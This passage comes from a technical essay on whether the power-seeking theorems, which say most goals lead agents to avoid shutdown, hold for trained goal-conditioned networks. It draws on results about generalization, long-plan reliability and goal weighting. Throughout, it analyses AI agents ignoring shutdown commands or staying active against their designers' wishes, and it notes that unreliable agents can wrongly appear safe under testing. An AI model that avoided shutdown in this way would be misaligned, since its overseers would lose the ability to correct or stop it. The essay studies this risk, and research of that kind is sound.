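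Blurring appears when the embedding has too few dimensions. In a four-room gridworld, Touati and Ollivier found that performance dropped with 25 dimensions, and heatmaps of the agent's value estimates were blurrier than with 75. The agent often stopped right next to its goal. This affects the majority conclusion only beside the pit, where an error of one cell decides whether the robot falls in. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen and monsters end the game, success rose steadily with the number of dimensions, and the best version matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals.

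An encoder can also distort goals by making distances symmetric. When Park and colleagues required the distance between two states to be the same in both directions, average success fell from 42% to 38%. Symmetric distances are especially unsuitable for shutdown, because a robot may be one step from the pit, while the distance from the pit to anywhere else is infinite. No symmetric embedding can represent both distances, so it has to misplace the pit relative to its surroundings, and the pit is the outcome that every retargeting moves.

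All these tests used goals that specify one target state. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested forward-backward agents on goals that assign values more broadly. The 13 tasks included making simulated robots walk, run and jump, and the embeddings had 50 dimensions (100 for the maze). Without training on the tasks' rewards, the agents reached 81% of the score of agents trained separately on each reward from the same data. Zheng and colleagues' simplified method improved on the standard one by 24% on average across ten sets of tasks. Both groups note that the policies are guaranteed to be optimal for all rewards only if the embedding is large enough. A typical rearrangement of a long list of values is also much less smooth than a reward for walking, and Touati and Ollivier expect their method to blur such local detail. These scores therefore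 probably overstate how well the encoders would handle a full orbit.

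## Behaviour on goals outside the training set

Even if the encoder gives every goal its own embedding, retargeting produces a great many embeddings that the policy never received in training but still has to act on. For example, if the maze's 100 positions lie in a row, the goal "get as close to position 100 as possible" gives position 1 the value 1, position 2 the value 2, and so on, so neighbouring positions differ in value by 1. Shuffling the values at random makes neighbours differ by about 34 on average, and the goal no longer resembles anything a person would ask for. Almost every member of the orbit is like this. The orbit has $100! \approx 10^{158}$ members, so training on a billion of them would cover about one in $10^{149}$.

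Single-position commands are an exception because their orbit has only 100 members. A robot that learns from its own runs practises every position it reaches, so "go to the pit" is the command most likely to be unfamiliar. The theorem's retargetings start from goals that favour $A$, so here each swap replaces an unfamiliar command with a familiar one. This helps because the count relies on the network behaving well after the swap.

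For an agent that learns a single goal, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* avoids the problem by permuting only the rewards of states the agent never visited in training. In a goal-conditioned network, however, the permuted list of rewards is an input. If the network never received that list during training, the training record does not determine how it responds.

### A guarantee from the nearest trained goal

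Under some conditions, one can bound how badly an agent does on a new goal by how far that goal is from its training goals. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) expresses the reward at each step as $\phi^\top w$, where $\phi$ is a vector of the step's features and $w$ is a weight vector that represents the goal. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted sum of features from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The value of that action under any goal $w$ is $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$, so evaluating it for an old policy on a new goal takes one dot product.

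The agent stores a policy for each trained goal $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and evaluates all of them on the new goal $w$. In every state it takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy, a rule the paper calls generalized policy improvement. If the estimated values are off by at most $\epsilon$, the resulting policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$Q^*_w(s,a) - Q^\pi_w(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

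where $Q^*_w$ is the best achievable value, $Q^\pi_w$ is the value the policy achieves and $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector.

The proof has three steps. First, if the rewards for two goals differ by at most $x$ at every step, then the best achievable values differ by at most $x/(1-\gamma)$, and so do any fixed policy's values under the two goals. The best policy for one goal is therefore within $2x/(1-\gamma)$ of the best achievable value on the other. Second, the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Third, $x$ is at most $\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between the two weight vectors.

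For a goal that assigns a value to every outcome, we can use one feature per outcome. Then $w$ is the list of values and $\phi_{\max}$ is 1. We can skip the last step and directly use $x$, the largest change in any single value.

### From lost value to wrong choices

As with encoder errors, a limit on lost value also limits wrong choices. A policy that loses at most $D$ in value can favour the wrong side only under goals where the best values in $A$ and $B$ differ by at most $2D$, or by at most $D$ if it always ends up on the same side under a given goal. The successor-feature bound covers only what happens after a given first action. Including that action divides the limit by $\gamma$, which makes little difference when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

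Suppose Pac-Man collects his outcome's value forever, has trained only on (10, 5, 0), and now faces (5, 10, 0). The largest change in any value is 5, so the bound on his loss is $10/(1-\gamma)$. But the ghost and the cherry differ by only $5/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound does not rule out that he goes to the ghost. This is true of every swap that moves the top value from $A$ to an outcome in $B$, because the swap changes two values by exactly the gap it creates. If Pac-Man has trained only on the original goal, the bound therefore never guarantees the right choice on the retargeted one. It does so only if another trained goal differs from the retargeted one by less than half the gap in every value.

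With many outcomes, most of the orbit can still lead to $B$ when the agent's loss is large. Suppose the outcomes have values 1 to 100, one outcome is in $A$ and the others are in $B$, and the agent loses at most 10 per step. It can wrongly choose $A$ only if $A$ has between the second and the eleventh highest value. At most 11% of the orbit then leads to $A$, and the ratio of $B$ to $A$ is still about 8 to 1. The majority holds even for a loss of 48 per step.

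Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 is much harder, because every goal in the orbit must then have a trained goal whose values all lie within 5 of its own. Each trained goal is that close to at most $11^{100} \approx 10^{104}$ goals in the orbit, so covering the whole orbit would take more than $10^{53}$ trained goals.

The second step of the proof gives a much stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on how far a new goal is from the training goals. Suppose the agent has stored 100 policies of the form "go to position $i$ and stay there". For any list of values, one of these policies goes to the best position, and the combined policy does at least as well as that policy. With accurate successor features, the agent chooses correctly for nearly every goal in the orbit after training on only 100 goals, even though most of the orbit is far from all of them. Having learned the right behaviours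 matters much more than having seen similar goals.

If that repertoire contains policies only for the pit and $m$ other positions, the agent picks the best of those $m+1$, which is the pit in one case out of $m+1$. The ratio is then $m$ to 1 instead of 99 to 1. If the repertoire has no policy for the pit, the agent never goes there, whatever the goal.

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-joint arm with twelve target positions, training the agent on four of them. Its performance also improved on the other eight. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so it could already represent the untrained goals.

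A typical goal-conditioned network has no library of stored policies, and the available guarantees are weaker. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, bound the loss of a policy that learns by imitating recorded actions:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big[\,e_{\text{fit}} + e_{\text{expert}} + d_1 + e_{\text{sample}}\,\big].$$

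Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $e_{\text{fit}}$ is the imitation error on the training data, $e_{\text{expert}}$ measures how far the imitated behaviour is from the best behaviour, and $e_{\text{sample}}$ shrinks as the data grows. $d_1$ measures the difference between the training and test distributions over situations and goals. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the two distributions do not overlap, as with a rearranged goal that never occurred in training. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is then at least $40{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while an agent with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ can lose at most $100\,R_{\max}$.

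### Success rates on unseen goals

Since the theory guarantees little, the best evidence is experimental. Researchers call a goal "unseen" in two different situations. In some tests, the goal lies in a region that the training data doesn't cover. In others, the data covers every region, but no single run connects the start to the goal, so the agent has to join pieces of different runs.

Yang and colleagues ran the stricter kind of test. They trained agents on recordings of a simulated robot arm or hand moving objects to targets in one region, such as the right side of a table, then tested them on targets in other regions. Of the 26 tasks, 9 had familiar goals and 17 had unfamiliar ones. The best agent imitated the recorded actions but gave more weight to actions it estimated to be better and to goals it was less certain about.

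*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 85 datasets, tests each agent on five fixed goals per task. For several mazes it provides one dataset of long runs and another of short runs that cover at most four cells, so an agent trained on the short runs has to combine as many as eight of them. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot arm that moves cubes and presses buttons, using the benchmark's existing long recordings and a new dataset of short ones.

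| Test | Agent | Familiar goals or long runs | Unseen goals or short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and hand, new regions (Yang and colleagues) | Weighted imitation | 91% | 71% |
| | Plain imitation | 60% | 22% |
| | Conservative value learning | 69% | 47% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze (Park and colleagues) | Two-level policy that sets its own subgoals | 91% | 67% |
| | Contrastive | 83% | 11% |
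| Cubes and buttons (Lawson and colleagues) | Plain imitation | 44% | 13% |
| | Imitation with imagined goals | not tested | 52% |

Lawson and colleagues produced the last result by changing the training goals. They trained a generative model to predict which states an agent would eventually reach if it could switch between the behaviours in different recordings, and used samples from this model as extra goals. In mazes with a simple moving point, average success rose from 31% to 79%, and in the largest from 0% to 54%. Sampling extra goals from within the short runs only raised the average to 37%, so most of the gain came from the new combinations. The model still generates only states that an agent could reach by joining recorded behaviours. The method adds these unseen combinations to the training set, and one could in principle add permuted goals in the same way.

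In the benchmark's button puzzle, the best method's success rate fell as the number of possible goals grew. Pressing a button flips its colour and those of its neighbours, and the goal is a pattern of colours. The method reached its goal in 95% of trials with 9 buttons (512 patterns), 26% with 16 buttons, and 12% with 24 buttons (16.8 million patterns). The hardest puzzles can require more than 20 presses, so part of the drop comes from longer plans.

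There is a partial theory of when success on nearby goals extends to distant ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) considers a policy that always reduces a learned distance to its goal. The distance obeys the triangle inequality and may differ between the two directions of travel. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment, if such a policy is optimal for every pair of states closer than some threshold, it is optimal for every pair. A goal at twice the threshold has a waypoint halfway, and the policy takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint. Repeating the argument doubles the range each time.

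In practice, the success rate falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. Let $\kappa$ be the share that remains. In a small navigation task, Myers and colleagues measured a $\kappa$ of about 0.5 for contrastive agents that use ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings, and about 0.8 for an agent built to satisfy the triangle inequality. If success is perfect at the trained distance, the second agent still succeeds 51% of the time at eight times that distance, while the straight-line agents succeed only 12.5% of the time. The theory assumes that training covered nearby goals everywhere, and the paper does not address completely unseen states.

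These success rates limit how often the network can favour $A$. Suppose a command names a target in $B$, the robot reaches it with probability $S$, and a share $p$ of its failures ends in $A$. The command favours $A$ only if

$$(1-S)\,p > \tfrac12.$$

No command with a success rate of 50% or more can favour $A$, wherever the robot ends up when it fails. At 22%, the rate for plain imitation in unfamiliar regions, the command favours $A$ if more than 64% of the failures end there. At 11%, the threshold is 56%. The published rates are averages over several goals, so the rates for individual goals can be much lower. To tell whether the majority still holds when success rates are low, we also need to know where the robot goes when it fails.

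### Which way the errors lean

Failures on unfamiliar goals usually follow a pattern. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. The paper notes that both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit everything the agent had experienced, so the training rewards did not distinguish between them.

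CoinRun agents do not receive their goal as a separate input, but moving the coin resembles retargeting. Suppose the coin could be in any of ten places in a level, and the agent always runs to the end of the level. If the end of the level belongs to $B$, the majority conclusion holds trivially. If it is the only outcome in $A$, the agent favours $A$ in all ten cases, so the conclusion fails.

To see how much such a habit matters, suppose a network falls back on it under a share $u$ of an orbit and otherwise chooses like an ideal rule, which sends $n/(n+1)$ of the goals to $B$. Let $b$ be the share of the fallback cases in which the habit leads to $B$. If the fallback cases are a representative sample of the orbit, the share of all goals that favour $B$ is

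$$(1-u)\,\frac{n}{n+1} + u\,b.$$

For $n = 99$ and $u = 0.3$, a habit that always leads to $B$ gives 99.3%, and one that always leads to $A$ gives 69.3%. In the second case, the majority for $B$ disappears when $u$ reaches $(n-1)/(2n)$, which is 49.5% for $n = 99$ and only 25% for $n = 2$. As $u$ approaches 1, the habit alone determines the count, so a majority for staying active would reflect what the network did in training rather than the larger number of outcomes in $B$.

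The direction of the habit depends partly on the learning method. Yang and colleagues tested agents that move a point on a plane, with recordings mostly in the upper half of a circle and test goals all around it. An agent trained with a conservative method, which assigns low values to actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half even when its goal was below, at least when the recordings were few and came from an expert. A less cautious method overestimated unfamiliar actions, so its agent avoided the recorded ones and took odd paths. If the recordings include shutdown but few of the outcomes in $B$, the conservative method's error adds to $A$, and the less cautious method's error would tend to add to $B$. If shutdown never appears in the recordings, these effects reverse.

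The recordings can also teach unintended habits. Lawson and colleagues noticed that in the original short-run maze datasets the recording continued after the agent had reached its goal, so the data contained many steps of idling. They collected new data that stopped at the goal, and existing methods did about as well on it or slightly better. Still, a network that imitates the idling could learn to stay where it is when it doesn't recognize its goal. If the idling happens at a charging dock that counts as part of $A$, these errors add to $A$. A robot whose recordings show only continuous work is more likely to keep working, so its errors add to $B$.

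In that second case, the errors that enlarge the majority include ignored shutdown commands, so a safety engineer may find a larger majority more worrying.

The proof that most goals compatible with training lead an agent to avoid shutdown assumes, as an acknowledged simplification, that training picks one of those goals at random. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because training probably produces whichever habit is easiest to learn. Two training runs of a goal-conditioned network could therefore succeed equally often on the training goals but differ on the rest of the orbit, with one network avoiding shutdown for most of those goals and the other accepting it for most of them.

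## Capability limits and long plans

A network can interpret an unfamiliar goal correctly and still lack the ability to achieve it. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this problem using Montezuma's Revenge, where $A$ is the set of outcomes inside the first room and $B$ is the set of outcomes that require leaving it. An agent that can't find the way out stays in $A$ whatever its goal.

### Two algorithms in Montezuma's Revenge

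DQN (deep Q-network) is a 2015 algorithm that learns Atari games from the screen by estimating the future score after each action. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the key in the first room, which earns points and opens the exits. Suppose its trainers reward it for the items it holds at the end, and vary how much each item is worth. DQN never holds an item, so it receives zero reward in every version and learns the same behaviour. More generally, rewards outside the first room can't teach an agent to leave if it never gets there during training.

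An algorithm that can explore three more rooms would find a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the agent can stay in the first room with its key, but swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Such an algorithm is simply retargetable, at least when every item has a different positive value.

Go-Explore searches much more widely by keeping an archive of the situations it has visited, returning to one of them, and only then exploring (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020, *First return, then explore*). It averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human player. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore to be even more retargetable because it discovers more of the options and remembers how to reach them, but they didn't test this by changing the reward.

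One version of Go-Explore uses a goal-conditioned policy to return to archived situations. Since such policies often struggle to reach distant states, Ecoffet and colleagues trained theirs to follow the best known route, one waypoint at a time. With hand-coded information about rooms and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points. One could retarget the network together with its archive to a distant room, but the network alone may only be able to reach nearby states.

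### How much exploration is enough

The five-action learner described earlier, with four actions in $B$ and one in $A$, needs far less exploration because its rewards are fixed, so it only has to try the best action once. After $T$ trials instead of 100, the bound on its chance of ending up with that action is $1 - (1 - \varepsilon/4)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as before, the bound first passes one half at 28 trials, where it is 50.8%.

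The theorem only requires the learner to pick the best action more than half the time. If that action is in $B$, the learner favours $B$. If actions in $A$ and $B$ tie for best, a learner with equal starting estimates doesn't favour $A$. The learner therefore favours $A$ only when the action in $A$ is strictly best. Swapping that action's reward with that of any of the other four makes the learner favour $B$. The four swapped goals are distinct because each has a different best action, so the learner is fourfold retargetable.

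The number of trials needed to find an option grows very quickly with the number of actions it takes to reach. If exactly one sequence of 10 actions works, and each action is a random choice among five, an attempt succeeds once in $5^{10}$ times, or about one in 9.8 million. An even chance of finding the sequence takes 6.8 million attempts. For a sequence of 100 actions, it takes about $5 \times 10^{69}$. Real games are easier because many sequences work, but *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the algorithm, notes that Montezuma's Revenge requires precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. An agent that could always return to its furthest point before exploring would need five attempts on average for each further action, or about 500 for all 100.

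If a goal-conditioned network never found an outcome during training, it probably can't reach that outcome under any command.

### Are more capable agents more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms are often impressive because they can be pointed at many different outcomes, and they expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable. High game scores are only weak evidence for this. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns multi-step skills from the structure of its own experience. On ten especially hard Atari games, Wayfarer set the record for agents trained on a single stream of experience, with some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge. This shows better exploration, which retargeting requires, but Wayfarer pursued only the game's own reward.

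Experiments with goal-conditioned agents come closer, since they test many commands. Wang and colleagues found that performance often jumped at a critical network depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers for a four-legged robot in a large maze and at 64 for a humanoid in a U-shaped one. They also trained networks of different depths only on start and goal pairs at most 3 units apart, then tested them on goals up to about 6 units away. The 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest of these goals, while the 4-layer network reached only the easiest.

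Another of their experiments qualifies Turner and Tadepalli's emphasis on exploration. A deep and a shallow network both learned only from data that another network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Wide exploration is therefore necessary, but a shallow network can't make full use of it.

Scale doesn't help every algorithm. Wang and colleagues saw little benefit from depth when agents learned from a fixed dataset, and little or none for methods that learn each state's value from the estimated value of the next. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained goal-conditioned agents on up to a billion recorded steps and removed test goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed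 completely at the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Increasing network size to 591 million parameters didn't fix these failures.

They attribute this to errors accumulating over long plans. They tested the explanation on a simulated combination lock, where each correct action moves the agent forward and any wrong action sends it back to the start. When the agent learned each value from the next step's estimate, its errors grew with the distance from the goal. Learning from estimates 64 steps ahead made the errors much smaller. On the robot tasks, letting one part of the policy choose subgoals for another also helped, although no method mastered all four tasks.

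In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues instead changed the training objective, so that agents learned to predict when they would reach a goal. These agents outperformed the deep networks of Wang and colleagues by a factor of 2 to 8 on long-distance locomotion tasks that don't require much balance. Larger language models also plan better. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), under one of the reward designs, success on a travel-planning test rose from 33.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 62.8% for one with 7 billion.

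The conjecture seems to hold as a tendency if the training method can use the extra scale. But these experiments measure whether agents follow instructions, and none of them permutes a goal to see whether the choice moves from $A$ to $B$.

### A model of long plans

We can use a simple model to work out how unreliability affects the majority. Suppose $A$ contains one outcome, which the agent can always reach, and $B$ contains $N$ outcomes that each require a long plan. A plan succeeds with probability $r$, which the agent knows, and a failed plan is worth nothing. Each goal gives every outcome an independent value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

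Let $a$ be the value of the outcome in $A$ and $M$ the highest value in $B$. The agent chooses $B$ when $rM > a$. Since $a$ is uniform, the chance that it lies below any number between 0 and 1 is that number, and the highest of $N$ uniform values averages $N/(N+1)$. The share of goals under which the agent chooses $B$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[rM] = \frac{rN}{N+1}.$$

If the agent is perfectly reliable, the fraction of retargetings that succeed is the one in the theorem. Otherwise, some retargetings fail. Suppose the agent can always reach an outcome in $A$ worth 0.6, but has only probability $r = 0.5$ of reaching the best outcome in $B$, which is worth 0.5. Swapping the two values makes the outcome in $B$ worth 0.6, but its expected value is only 0.3. The outcome in $A$ is now worth 0.5, so the agent still chooses $A$.

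If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, a plan of $L$ steps succeeds with probability $r = 0.99^L$. When $N$ is large, $B$ loses its majority once $r$ falls below one half, which happens at 69 steps. It happens at 7 steps if each step is 90% reliable and at 693 if each is 99.9% reliable. With only two outcomes in $B$, as in Pac-Man, $r$ has to stay above 0.75, so at 99% reliability $B$ loses its majority at 29 steps.

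The ratio shrinks much sooner. However many outcomes $B$ contains, the ratio of goals that choose $B$ to goals that choose $A$ stays below $r/(1-r)$, which is 9 to 1 for plans that succeed 90% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli's very large $n$ for the screens outside the first room of Montezuma's Revenge therefore gives little information about an agent that fails to carry out one plan in ten.

These results depend on what happens after a failure. If a failed plan is worth $f$ instead of nothing, the share becomes

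$$\frac{rN}{N+1} + (1-r)f.$$

With $f = 0.25$ and a large $N$, the 99% reliable agent keeps its majority for $B$ at up to 109 steps, instead of 68. If a failed plan leaves the agent at a random outcome in $B$, such as when a robot gets lost but keeps running, then $f$ averages one half and $B$ always keeps its majority, however unreliable the agent is.

### Do failures really compound?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the same curve to software tasks, proposing that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute that a human would need for the task. An agent's half-life is then the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the model predicts that it succeeds 80% of the time at about a third of that length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which supplied the data, the 50% lengths were 4 to 6 times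 the 80% lengths, so success declines more gradually than a single half-life implies.

Ord, who proposed the half-life model, concluded in 2026 that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve can't establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because the tasks that still succeed at long durations are mostly the easy ones.

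Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the risk within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, so the curve for two successes is the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. For five frontier models in an older dataset, Zhao found a smaller shift, which suggests that the risk rises as a task goes on. This result rests on assumptions that we can't check with the data, and in a newer dataset it depends on how researchers obtained the human times. The shift could also be smaller because human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

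Which explanation is correct can determine whether an agent chooses $B$ under most goals. Let $B$ contain 98 outcomes, and suppose the agent's plans for them succeed half the time on average. If every plan has a 50% chance of success, the agent chooses $B$ under 49.5% of goals. If half the plans always work and the other half never do, an agent that knows which is which has 49 reliable outcomes and chooses $B$ under 98% of goals. Even two reliable outcomes are enough for it to choose $B$ under two-thirds of goals.

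Software agents seem to fall between these extremes. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all successes or all failures), compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. However, the agent also has to know which of its plans will work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language-model agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model and reports that long runs tend to end either well or catastrophically, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict. An agent that also can't predict how its runs will end would give each of the 98 plans an even chance of success and lose the majority.

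### Why weak agents can look safe

In the model, a lack of ability reduces only $B$, because the outcome in $A$ is always within reach. If the agent reached the outcome in $A$ only with probability $q$, and $q$ were at least $r$, the share choosing $B$ would be

$$\frac{r}{q}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

An agent that is equally unreliable at reaching every outcome keeps the full majority in favour of staying active. The majority shrinks because shutting down usually takes one step, while most other outcomes take many and so give an unreliable agent more chances to fail. If shutting down takes more steps than the alternatives, for example because the switch is at the far end of the building, unreliability can favour staying active instead.

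The table shows the effect for plans of 100 steps when $B$ contains 99 outcomes.

| Reliability per step | Chance that a plan succeeds | Share of goals choosing $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 61% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 90% |

The agent's preferences among outcomes are the same in every row. When it errs in 2 of every 100 steps, it accepts shutdown under 87% of goals, but when it errs in 1 of every 200, it avoids shutdown under most goals. Someone who tested it only at 98% accuracy might therefore wrongly conclude that it has no tendency to avoid shutdown.

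Turner and Tadepalli argued in 2022 that training an agent was not dangerous at the time, because agents couldn't learn the complex action sequences needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. In their view, optimal policies already tended to stay active in this way.

Recent agents can carry out much longer plans, but unevenly. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five language models on simulated business tasks of increasing size. In one environment, FieldOps, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.7% to zero as the workload grew about sixteenfold, while Grok still succeeded in 70% of the largest tasks. In two other environments, all five models failed every task at the largest size. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) made existing benchmark tasks harder, and success rates fell in all 18 comparisons. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from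 86.67% to 28.57%.

If we use those two rates as $r$ in the model, with many outcomes in $B$, the same agent would choose $B$ under about 87% of goals when the plans are easy and 29% when they are hard. So a test with hard plans could make shutdown look like the agent's usual choice, and a more capable agent could reverse the result while ranking outcomes the same way.

### The first step and the final outcome

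The analysis so far covers only what the agent aims for, and an agent that aims for $B$ under most goals can still be more likely to end up in $A$. Suppose the 99% reliable agent from the table ignores its own unreliability. Its first step is toward $B$ under 99% of goals, but its 100-step plans succeed only 37% of the time. If every failure is fatal and death counts as part of $A$, the agent is more likely to end up in $A$ than in $B$ under every goal.

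An agent that accurately estimates its own abilities sets out for 36% of goals and reaches its target in about 13% of all runs. An overconfident agent sets out more often, so it takes more of the steps that keep its options open. For someone trying to switch the agent off, the first step may matter more than the outcome, because a robot that breaks down an hour after avoiding the switch has still avoided it.

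Turner and Tadepalli prove a related inequality for Montezuma's Revenge. The agent is at least as likely to have left the first room by step 1,000 as it is to end on a screen that it could see only by leaving. A majority result for those final screens therefore also holds for leaving the room. The converse can fail, because an agent may leave, come back and wait in the first room.

Sometimes an agent needs a long plan to choose even its first step. Wang and colleagues tested a maze where the robot has to start by moving away from its goal. The 4-layer network appeared to rate positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the wall, whereas the 64-layer network had learned the shape of the maze. A weak agent can get the first step wrong if the only way to keep its options open leads away from its goal.

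Reaching the target doesn't determine how the run ends either. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues point out that the usual success rate counts a run as successful if the agent enters the goal region even once. When they trained a simulated humanoid only to arrive as soon as possible, it lunged at the target and fell over. If lying on the floor counts as $A$, such an agent could have a perfect success rate and still end every run in $A$. The earlier rule that no command with a success rate of at least 50% can favour $A$ therefore assumes that the run ends at the target.

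*Arrive and Survive* (2026) found the same problem in the deep networks that Wang and colleagues introduced, which often reached the commanded goal but did not stay there safely. Training with a signal that marks failures increased the average time at the goal in all 12 tasks. In the tasks where the researchers varied depth, an 8-layer network trained this way matched or outperformed a 64-layer network trained with the original method.

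## Which goals the majority is counted over

The majority conclusion gives every rearrangement of a goal the same weight, but people give some goals daily and others never. So even if a network carried out every command perfectly, the conclusion would leave open whether it seeks power for most of the goals people give it.

### What sets the rarity factor

The rarity factor $c$ depends on how unevenly people use the commands. With no failures or collisions, it cuts the guaranteed ratio from $n$ to $n/c$. For example, a household robot might obey each of 100 commands, one of which is "switch off", with the other 99 equally common. The majority for staying on disappears when people ask the robot to switch off as often as they ask for everything else combined, at which point $c$ equals $n$.

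A single rare command can ruin this bound. If nobody ever asks the robot to stand on the balcony, $c$ is infinite, although the robot's behaviour has hardly changed. Giving each swap its own rarity factor $c_i$ fixes this:

$$w(O_B) \;\ge\; \Big(\frac{1}{c_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{c_n}\Big)\,w(O_A).$$

A swap that leads to a goal nobody gives now adds nothing to the sum and does no harm.

The factor can also be below 1. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that earns 1 for being in the initial state and 0 anywhere else, so it learns to stand still. Swapping the rewards of the initial and final states changes the goal to finishing the game, which people want from an agent far more often than standing still.

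For goals that assign a value to every outcome, $c$ is usually the larger number. Turner later objected to the theorems on the grounds that designers use rewards generated by short rules, such as rewarding a football agent for touchdowns or a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube, whereas most rearrangements of those rewards follow no rule.

One possible reply is that rearranging a simple goal makes it only slightly more complicated, but the added complexity can grow with the complexity of the environment. Here a goal's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and each extra bit halves the goal's probability. A program could take a goal that leads to $A$, search the environment for a swap that carries $A$ into $B$, and apply that swap to the goal. Turner once argued that the extra length was the same for every environment, but withdrew the claim. The program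 also needs a description of the environment it searches, which takes more bits when the environment is complex.

Even if that description were free, this argument could not prove a majority. Singling out one of $n$ swaps takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, which makes each retargeted goal $n$ times rarer. If the rest of the program takes $h$ bits, then $c = n\,2^h$ and the guaranteed ratio is

$$\frac{n}{c} = 2^{-h}.$$

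The number of swaps cancels out. With $h = 3$, the goals that lead to $B$ are guaranteed only an eighth as much weight as those that lead to $A$, whether there are 99 swaps or a million. Giving some swaps shorter names doesn't help, because the others then need longer ones.

This limits what the argument can prove, but the real ratio may be much higher. Many retargeted goals also have short descriptions. For example, "go to position 7" is no longer than "go to the pit". If agents mostly receive simple goals, the size of $B$ matters less than whether those goals lead to $A$.

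### Goals described by features

Turner responded to the problem of implausible goals by changing what gets permuted. In practice, a reward usually depends on a few features of the outcome. In Montezuma's Revenge, these could be the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end. A goal is then a list of four weights, one for each kind of item, and retargeting swaps these weights instead of the values of individual screens.

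An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's weight can therefore be swapped with any of three others, and Turner and Tadepalli prove the majority conclusion with $n = 3$. The value of $n$ is enormous for goals that assign a value to every screen.

Four different positive weights can be arranged in 24 ways, and the key has the highest weight in 6 of them. An agent that could hold only one item would do best with something from another room under the other 18. The paper notes that an agent able to explore a few more rooms can finish with both a sword and a key. That agent would do better by leaving under all 24 arrangements, so three to one is the minimum ratio of arrangements that favor leaving to those that favor staying.

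Describing goals by features reduces $c$ as well as $n$, because a designer can easily type in four weights, and someone who values the key most could just as well have valued the sword most. But when $n$ is small, less uneven use is enough to weaken the guarantee. If the key has the highest weight in 80% of the goals people actually give, and the other three items share the remaining 20% equally, then $c = 12$ and the guaranteed ratio falls to one to four.

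Counting over features can also raise $n$. In a small gridworld of Turner's, an agent that goes left can reach two final states and one that goes right can reach three. Counting over states guarantees that at least half of all rearrangements favour going right. The final squares on the left show a triangle, and those on the right show a circle or a star. If the agent cares only about the shape, the guaranteed share rises to two thirds.

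Other features remove the majority. If a goal consists of one weight for being alive and one for being dead, the split is one to one, whereas it might be 1,000 to one in the same environment if goals assigned values to states. Turner also describes a map on which the left leads to the coordinates $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the right to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. An agent with negative weights on both coordinates goes left even if the two weights are swapped, although the map looks balanced. The theorem carries over to features if swapping two states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping two of them, but this map doesn't meet that condition.

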